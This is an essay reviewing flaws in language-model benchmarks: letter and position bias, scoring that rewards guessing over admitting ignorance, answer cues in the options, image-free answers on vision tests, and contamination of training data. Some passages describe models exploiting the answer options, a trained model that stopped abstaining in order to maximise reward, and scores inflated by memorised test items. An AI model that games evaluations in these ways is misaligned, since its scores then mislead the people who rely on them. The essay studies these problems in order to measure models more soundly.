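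The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Nvr-X-MMLU. Suppose two models both know 19.1% of the answers, but one guesses uniformly on the rest and the other always guesses A. Both would score about 0.393 on ordinary MMLU if the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. On Nvr-X-MMLU, the first would still score 0.393, but the second would score 0.191. Moore and colleagues present the new score as a better measure of understanding, but it removes the points gained by guessing only from the model that always guesses A. The benchmark therefore detects a preference for one letter well but is a poor estimate of knowledge. Averaging the four versions and then correcting for guessing would give both models the same score.

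The correction assumes that test-takers either know the answer or know nothing, which is true of few of them. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, and the formula counts part of its success as knowledge and the rest as luck. A model might also rule out options from their wording alone.

A habit of choosing one letter distorts a model's score most when the model has partial knowledge of the answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, answered A when "heat" was option A. When the researchers moved "heat" to B, C and D, the model still answered A, although A now stood for electrical, solar or light energy. It gave "heat" a probability of 44%, 44% and 32% in those three orders, so it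 had partial knowledge of the answer, but its preference for the first option was slightly stronger.

### Letters and positions in newer models

Moore and colleagues tested five small models and lacked the resources to include worked examples before each question, although evaluators commonly put five in an MMLU prompt. They left open whether the effect would persist in larger models or with examples.

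Most later researchers have moved the correct answer around and measured how accuracy changes. This is simpler than measuring base rates, but it mixes label bias with position bias. Label bias is a preference for a letter, perhaps because "A" is common in English, and position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers moved the correct answer to each of the four places. Some models avoided D, but the test could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last place.

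In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU four times per model, with every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D, and reported the gap between each model's best and worst scores. In English, with no examples and no written reasoning, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model; 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters; and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but not always. The gap was 12.1 points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 6.6 for the 8-billion version.

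Adding worked examples to the prompt did not remove the bias and sometimes made it much worse. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose to 56.9 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 10.1. Li and colleagues suspect that an uneven mix of answer letters in the examples may add to the bias. Telling models to think step by step worked better, cutting the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points in English but was 20.8 in Chinese, so a small gap in one language doesn't guarantee a small gap in another. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's mode for reasoning at length before answering reduced its bias further.

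An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) let Llama 3.1 8B write up to 100 tokens of reasoning, then asked it about each option in turn and compared the probabilities of "Yes". Without reasoning, the model favoured C and avoided D. With reasoning, it chose C nearly every time and never chose D, and base rates accounted for 93% of the variation in its choices, up from 68%. It also chose letters with high base rates less often, which the researchers could not explain. The bias shrank when the model reasoned about each option separately. The short limit on reasoning and the indirect way of reading the answer may explain why this result differs from that of the later experiment, in which models wrote out their own answers.

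Ok and colleagues distinguish how often a model changes its answer when the options move from whether the changed answers favour particular letters. A single bias figure combines the two. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. Accurate models changed their answers much less often, and the changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close, as in the radiator example.

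When the researchers put all the correct answers under one letter, accuracy on tests with at least three options varied by 16.7 points on average depending on the letter. They then estimated each model's letter preference from a small sample of questions and divided it out of the probabilities for the rest. This reduced the variation to 9.6 points but raised accuracy by only half a point. Letter habits in these models were therefore large enough to distort scores on a test with an uneven answer key, but they lowered scores very little on average when the key was even.

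In 15.4% of comparisons between two models, which one scored higher depended on how the answer options were rotated, both before and after correcting for letter preferences. A second method, which combines the model's probabilities for the original and reversed orders, lowered this share to 10.6% and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also made models repeat the same wrong answer across rotations more often, so a model whose answers become more consistent does not necessarily become more accurate.

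Ok and colleagues gave three recent commercial models 535 MMLU questions and asked for one-letter replies. A statistical test found no letter preference in any of the models, although the test was conservative and could have missed a small one. The models changed some answers when the researchers reordered the answer options, but they did so almost as often when a question was repeated in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers on a plain repeat and 1.6% after a reordering. Only GPT-6 Luna changed significantly more answers after a reordering, 21.0% compared with 16.8% on a plain repeat. The crude habit of answering A seems to have mostly disappeared from models like these, at least in English.

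Uneven answer keys may become more common because developers increasingly use models to write test questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models place the correct answers unevenly in the multiple-choice questions they write. Llama models tend to put them at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend to put them at B, and nearly all the models put too few at D. A model that tends to guess the same letters would gain points on such a test. Designers can easily prevent this by shuffling the options after the questions are written.

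### When guessing beats admitting ignorance

A model's habit of favoring certain answer letters affects which guess it makes, but the scoring rule determines whether guessing raises its score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks reward models for guessing when they should admit that they don't know. They think this helps explain why hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated confidently) have been so hard to eliminate.

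Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so answering is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even for a guess at a stranger's birthday, where *p* is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

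Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right.

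Kalai and colleagues propose to set a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the instructions, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2) and 0.9 means 9. The correction for guessing is a special case. On a four-option test it deducts a third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.25, so a blind guess gains nothing on average and anything better than a blind guess is still worth making.

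India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine use penalties like these, and the American SAT once did. The proposal's main new idea is to announce the threshold and apply it to the benchmarks developers already compete on. The researchers argue that a separate test of honesty would have little influence if dozens of better-known tests still rewarded guessing. Announcing the threshold would also let a single model adapt and score best at every level, whereas with a secret threshold, either a model that guesses often or one that guesses rarely could score higher, depending on the level.

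It is harder to show that scoring rules cause models to guess, since developers don't train a model directly on its benchmark score. The best evidence comes from training experiments. *KARL* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for right answers and got nothing for wrong answers or abstentions. Its accuracy improved, but it stopped abstaining. When training also penalized wrong answers, models often learned to abstain on every question.

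### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

The proposal works as intended only if models adjust their answers to the stated rule, and many do not. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. Even at the highest penalties, the models almost never abstained. The researchers then applied the same break-even rule to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or abstain. This reduced all ten models' losses on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. But because the models had overstated their confidence, they still scored lower than a model that abstained on everything, some slightly and others by a wide margin.

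In the later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) changed the rule so that abstaining earns *t* points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. As before, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above the threshold *t*. Moon (2026) tested four frontier models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by never answering.

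Moon's own experiment shows how easily evaluators can mistake a response to the prompt's wording for good judgement. With the threshold at 0.75, twelve versions of small open models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, although the rule calls for them to abstain more. Larger models can depend on wording too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers reworded it.

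A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers would measure partly what a model knows, partly how well it judges its own knowledge, and partly how it reacts to the instructions. Its reaction to the instructions adds construct-irrelevant variance (score differences unrelated to the ability being tested) unless the benchmark is also meant to test instruction following. Evaluators can reduce this variance by collecting an answer and a confidence figure for every question, then counting answers below a chosen confidence threshold as abstentions. The score then depends on the evaluators' threshold as well as on the model.

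### The case for rewarding guesses

Sensible guessing is arguably a skill. A doctor who has narrowed a diagnosis to two possibilities often has to start treatment, and a model that can narrow down the answers in the same way is more useful than one that says it doesn't know. Right-or-wrong scoring reflects this reasonably well. If a model can rule out two of four options and guesses between the rest, it earns half a point per question on average, compared with a quarter point for blind guessing and a full point for knowing the answer. With a high confidence threshold for answering, it would score the same as a model with no idea.

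The reply is right about guesses that draw on partial knowledge of the subject, and a score based on best guesses is valid evidence for a claim about best guesses. But the reply doesn't justify choosing A by default, which draws on no knowledge of the subject. Moore and colleagues accept that a model specialised for strategic behaviour may do badly on Nvr-X-MMLU without being a poor model.

The separate shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are more helpful than any single score to a user who has to decide how much a mistake matters, because the user can apply any penalty to them. In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini leads by two points if wrong answers carry no penalty, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one.

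## Can a model find the answer without doing the intended task?

Many models gain points from the wording of the answer options, because people and programs tend to write right answers differently from wrong ones.

Storks and colleagues divide the biases in benchmark data into three types. Label-distribution bias means that some answers are correct more often than others. Question-type bias means that the questions call for too narrow a range of knowledge or reasoning, which designers can look for by counting how often questions start with each word. Superficial-correlation bias is an accidental connection between an item's wording and its correct answer, and it is the hardest of the three to find and avoid.

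### How writers give the answer away

In the Story Cloze Test, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses the more plausible of two endings. In one story, Karen goes to an exhilarating concert with her new college roommate. In one ending they become good friends, and in the other Karen hates her roommate. Storks and colleagues report that a system that read only the two endings chose correctly up to 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wrong endings contained more negative words, such as "hates", while right endings were more enthusiastic and had more exclamation marks.

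Crowd workers wrote these endings, and people who write many items in a hurry fall back on habits. The habits are easiest to see in textual entailment, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A worker can quickly write a contradiction by putting "nobody" in the second sentence, or an implied sentence by deleting a few words from the first or replacing a specific word with a general one such as "animal". Sentences that fit neither label tend to be longer. The second sentence alone therefore gives clues to the label, and a system that read only that sentence did better on six entailment datasets than always guessing the most common label.

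On another entailment test, a classifier that checked only for negation scored 61%. Random guessing among three labels would score 33%, but always giving the most common label could score much more. The survey doesn't report that baseline for this test or for the picture questions, which models answered correctly up to 48% of the time without the picture, so we can't tell how many points came from the cues in either case.

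These are all partial-input tests. An evaluator withholds something the task supposedly requires and checks whether the model still beats a trivial method. In a choices-only test, the evaluator withholds the question.

### Why filtering out the cues did not last

Benchmark designers tried to automate the search for cues. In SWAG, a 2018 benchmark, a model must choose the most plausible of four continuations. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right one is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The designers chose the wrong continuations by adversarial filtering. They used a language model to generate far more than they needed, trained classifiers on part of the data to detect the fakes in the rest, and discarded the fakes that were easy to detect.

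SWAG was hard for the best systems when it came out, but a new model soon solved it. Its 2019 successor, HellaSwag, added that model to the filter and used a better language model to write the wrong endings. People reportedly scored about 95% on HellaSwag, and the models of the time scored less than 50%.

One item, printed in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the wrong endings, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head. That would be odd in any story, so a reader could rule it out without knowing this one.

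Odd endings like this are common, as Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in the public validation set and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. It found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the items, including a tip about making car seats from "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". It also found language errors in 24.1% of right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. Each set contains three endings, so if errors occurred independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings would have one, which is much closer to the rate for right endings.

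Chizhov and colleagues then removed the context or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, and about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same, including wrong ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, 69% of answers were unchanged without the context, but only 43% were right both times. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 47%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B, which chose from a list of all four endings, fell from 92% to 70%. The context helped both models, but they got most of their points without it.

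A filter removes only the cues its classifiers can detect. The original GPT model, from 2018, generated HellaSwag's wrong endings, and its mistakes are much easier for later models to detect. Storks and colleagues wondered in 2019 whether anyone could ever remove all the statistical biases.

### What a model could learn and what it uses

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for cues more aggressively by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column below applies the correction for guessing.

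| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag on which models had done worse when prompted without the context. After training, Qwen3-4B, still without the context, did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. The cleaning had removed cues that models used without special training, but left others that a model could learn. MMLU-Pro has a similar problem. It used wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options per question from four to ten, which should have made guessing harder. Qwen3-4B got 23% of these questions right from the options alone without special training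 and 41% with it, probably because machine-written options have a recognisable style.

These figures show how much information the options contain but, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, not how much of that information a model uses when it can also read the question.

Editing only the answer options gives more direct evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedQA-MM* with multiple-choice questions about medical images. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. GPT-5.4 reworded the options to remove the difference while preserving the medical content and the correct answer. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the reworded wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. The rewording may also have made the reworded wrong options more believable, in which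 case length doesn't explain the whole drop. In another 101 questions, removing words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Such cues therefore affect ordinary scores, at least on questions that contain them, but much less than the choices-only results might suggest.

### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in a multiple-choice test the options can affect that reasoning. A model can try each offered number in an equation to see which one works, or notice that its own result is not on the list and try again. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured the effect with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one format, the model saw the question and options and then reasoned. In another, it saw only the question and had to produce an answer.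 In a third, it reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to choose a letter without further reasoning.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models finished reasoning before they saw the options. When models could reason about the options, the larger ones did much better than in free text. Raman and colleagues report that all models above roughly 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 percentage points. However, OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, could have gained at most 22.7 points, because it already scored 77.3% in free text.

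Some gain is inevitable, since a model can guess when it has options. Raman and colleagues subtract this by comparing the multiple-choice score with what the model would get if it knew its free-text answers and guessed the rest. With *k* options, a free-text score *F* and a multiple-choice score *M*, the excess is

*M* − [*F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*].

A model that scores 60% when it answers in free text should score 70% on a four-option test, because it would guess a quarter of the remaining 40% correctly. If it scores 90%, it has an excess of 20 points that guessing doesn't explain. Nearly every model had an excess.

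Raman and colleagues call this excess "exploitation", which is a stronger word than the measurement supports. Some of the excess may come from models recognising a right answer they could not produce unaided, which is a weaker but real form of knowledge. Some may come from the marking, because the free-text grader used strict rules to compare numbers and expressions and could reject a right answer in an unexpected form. The researchers tested one alternative to exploitation, that models work out a nearly right answer and then pick the closest option. This explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

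The researchers also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct, and made that statement true in 1/*k* of the questions. Models that reasoned first without options and then again with the altered list scored 2 to 15 points below their ordinary multiple-choice results. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model correctly chose the new statement 58% of the time and a wrong option the rest of the time.

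Harder wrong options did not reliably stop models from exploiting the answer options. Without special training, most models were less able to exploit MMLU-Pro's options than MMLU's. But reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's.

### When a model works out the hidden question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) challenge the view, often held by researchers, that a test must be faulty if models can do well on it from the answer options alone. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. Every model scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% this way on ARC, which consists of school science questions, mostly with four options. Reasoning improved scores in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of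 model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was hidden. If models succeeded mainly by hunting for cues in the options, reasoning might have done more to raise their options-only scores.

Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. Some strategies were as shallow as critics had feared. For example, one model preferred 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Other strategies used scientific knowledge that ARC is supposed to test, such as rejecting an option because spiders eat insects, not grass. Models also guessed what the question was and answered that. Among the explanations that did this, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of successful cases and 9% of unsuccessful ones. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

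Written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers tested them. GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the explanation more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted oddities in the options, such as a duplicate of the right answer, the models either mentioned them or changed their answers. The explanations are therefore useful evidence, though they may be incomplete. The models might also have memorized some questions during training, although no guessed question matched the original word for word.

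The skill of inferring a hidden question can't raise a model's score on the ordinary test, because that test shows the question. But a model can raise its score by picking the option that differs from the rest. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked, though the question still tested the same chemistry.

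If a model can answer an item from the options alone, that is a reason to inspect the item, but whether it needs repair depends on how the model got the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, found that models given the full question did much better on items they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on items flagged for shortcuts. So deleting every item that models can answer without the question might mostly remove easy items.

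If a model fails a choices-only test, in which it sees the answer options but not the question, the benchmark may still contain shortcuts. Another model, or the same model with a different prompt, might find a usable cue in the options, and the test cannot detect cues in the question.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Correct answers from only part of the input are harder to excuse when the missing part is a picture and the benchmark is meant to test vision, because the model may be using real medical or scientific knowledge but is not using vision.

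*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks but left out the images without saying so. The models often described the absent images in detail. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

The share of its score that a model keeps without images overstates what it can do without them, because some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% correctly with the images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its score. But Asadi and colleagues used a version with four options, where guessing earns 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the share to about 45%. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, for which guessing alone would earn about half the points.

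Chest X-ray scores also need to be compared with a baseline. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only model scored 55.3%, ahead of two models that had the images. Answering "No" every time would have scored 52.0%, so the text-only model gained little from the wording of the questions, and the two models it beat did worse than a constant answer.

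Asadi and colleagues have stronger evidence from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the benchmark's public training questions, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The small model had an unfair advantage because it was trained on the benchmark's own style of question, but the result still counts against the benchmark, because the model outscored the others without seeing the X-rays.

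#### Knowledge or patterns in the test

A model can answer questions without the visual input by using its knowledge of the world or patterns in the test, and designers need to know which. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested every part. The model's improvement over its score before this training shows how much it could learn from patterns in the test.

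Training lowered the score on MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed, by 0.7 points. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the picture, so its success probably came mostly from knowledge. Training raised the score on VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos, by 17.9 points. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2", so a model can do well on them by learning to answer "2".

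Brown and colleagues filtered out the most predictable VSI-Bench questions, 54% of the total. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap.

Filtering can also remove too many questions. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so the procedure discards many sound questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. On the filtered version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored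 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. Similarly, models scored 5.2% from the text alone on Wang and colleagues' filtered set of 1,000 medical questions, although two of its three source datasets have five options, where guessing would earn 20%. Asadi and colleagues say their filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

A better approach is to write open-ended questions that require the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 visual reasoning tasks, and a judge model marks the answers against rubrics. Without the pictures or videos, GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts, though it passed 67 at least once. Most of those 67 had two possible answers. One of the others asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, which almost gives away the answer, a flash flood.

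### Taking the options away

Removing the options from ordinary text questions also removes the cues in those options, but a person or program then has to mark free-text answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

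The first test of the method used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check exactly. Graders were scored on their agreement with that check, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When comparing responses with the reference answer, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 0.98. Without the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72. Multiple-choice results agreed only weakly (0.26) with whether a model could solve the same problem in free text, mostly because the model picked the right options for problems it could not solve.

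For subjects without exact checks, people marked 800 free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard graduate-level science questions. Recent models that compare answers with reference answers agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. The markers also used the reference answers, so this shows that models can match answers reliably but doesn't show that the reference answers are right.

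When answer matching replaced multiple choice, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% and the best model scored 60%, so a benchmark that had looked nearly solved became difficult again. Some models also moved several places in the rankings. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

The main drawback of removing the answer options is that many questions become unusable. Many make sense only with their options, as in "Which of the following is true?", and others have several right answers. Dropping these removed more than half the items and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The resulting benchmark reduces one threat to validity but introduces another, because it covers less of the original subject matter.

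*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps marking simple, in which the model must answer several questions from one pool of their combined options. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.7% on GPQA with ordinary options and 81.2% with pooled ones, while its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. Part of any drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. The pool can also accidentally contain a second right answer to a question, so three other models check for one.

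Answer matching has a weakness that multiple-choice scoring doesn't. The matcher might accept a vague answer, or several answers given at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching arouses suspicion.

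## Has the model seen the questions before?

Even a test without answer options can mislead if its questions and answers were in the model's training data. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, where most benchmarks are also available, often with their answer keys. Test items can reach a model in several ways, each of which weakens a different conclusion people draw from scores.

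### How test items reach a model

The most obvious way for a model to see the questions beforehand is through a direct copy. A program that gathers web pages for training picks up the published benchmark file, and the model memorizes some of the answers. A right answer is then no longer evidence that the model can solve even that question.

Developers commonly delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but reworded copies escape this filter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 and other open models on reworded test items. The models improved on unseen items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that merely resembled the test items had no such effect. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded copies could raise scores on the unseen items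 about as much as exact copies did. A score inflated this way may still predict success on more items from that benchmark, but it is poor evidence of the wider ability the benchmark is named for.

A model can also learn an answer from online discussion without seeing the test question. People post worked solutions, and software projects publish notes describing each change to their code. When this happens, an evaluator can't conclude that the model worked out the answer from the information in the question.

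Developers can also produce training data that resembles the test, as the makers of the small GSM8K models did with artificial word problems. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes the scores less predictive of performance on other tasks. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for models, because developers can adapt them to a test much more thoroughly. The problem mainly affects comparisons between models trained on such data and models that weren't.

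Finally, choosing among versions of a model by their test scores can inflate the reported score, even if the training data contained no test questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 80% of an endless supply of GSM8K-style problems. On the 1,319 test problems, each version's score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If these variations are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82% on average. Releasing that version and reporting its score would therefore overstate its accuracy on new problems by about two points on average.

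### Looking for copies

Researchers can search published training data for test questions, but most leading developers don't publish theirs. Some benchmark designers put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files. It helps only if people who copy the questions also copy the marker and developers then remove the marked pages. Someone who discusses a question on a forum is unlikely to include the marker.

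Finding a benchmark's questions in the training data doesn't show how much they raised a model's score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study of two coding benchmarks in which models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to the training data than on those least similar. The difference may be partly due to memory, but problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

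Researchers who can't see the training data must rely on indirect signs. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) combines three of them to study MMLU. The second and third experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

In the first experiment, the researchers took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening of each. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search excerpts and the right answer appeared there word for word. The flagged share was 13.8% overall, ranging from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science and mathematics. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, 66.7%, but that is only six questions out of nine.

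The true share could be lower, because a page on the web may not be in a model's training data, or higher, because search excerpts cover very little of the web. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the field. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, multiplying each field's accuracy by its contamination rate and by 0.4, a constant they attribute to earlier work.

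For the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. The paraphrases used different words, and the indirect versions described the key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o, which wrote both versions, gained 0.6 points on the indirect versions and 8.9 on the paraphrases.

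These drops could have occurred because the models could no longer recall memorized answers or because the new wording was harder. An indirect version adds a step, because the model has to work out what the description refers to before answering. The paper describes no check that the rewritten questions were equally hard or kept the same correct answer. It also gives two averages for the same drop, 7.0 points in its results by model and 11.5 in its results by subject. A better design would also reword some unpublished questions. If rewording lowers a model's score by five points on unpublished questions and twelve on public ones, the extra seven are a reasonable estimate of what memory contributed.

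In the third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar tested recall directly. They hid one wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to write the hidden option. Separately, they hid one word of the question and asked the model to supply it. They counted a question as memorised if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or supplied the exact word. On average, 72.5% of questions met this standard.

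This figure probably greatly overestimates memorisation. The researchers compare it with the success rate of nearly blind guessing, but a model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence. If three options read "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is easy to infer. Measuring how often good guessing succeeds would require the same test on unpublished questions, which the study does not include. The models reproduced the hidden option word for word in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence of memory, though guessing could explain some of those too.

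DeepSeek-R1 reproduced at least half of the hidden option 76.6% of the time, the highest rate of the six models, but never gave an exact option or word in 1,026 attempts. In the second experiment, it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, barely above chance. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the model had memorised the questions in a diffuse form. A simpler explanation is that their software misread its replies.

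The paper also says that its three experiments agree on which fields are most contaminated. The first and third put science and mathematics at the top, but the largest drops in the second were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each. To connect these drops with the web search, the paper cites the contamination rates for accounting and philosophy, which are different subjects. The study gives good evidence that many MMLU questions are easy to find online, but much weaker evidence of how much memorization raises models' scores.

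### Is it cheating to have learned the answer?

A defender of MMLU could reply that a knowledge test should reward what a model has learned. If a model can name the nerve that controls a muscle because its training data included an anatomy textbook, its answer reflects the knowledge the question tests. Some of the overlap in the web search may be harmless for the same reason, since many lecture notes on subjects such as anatomy and physics are online.

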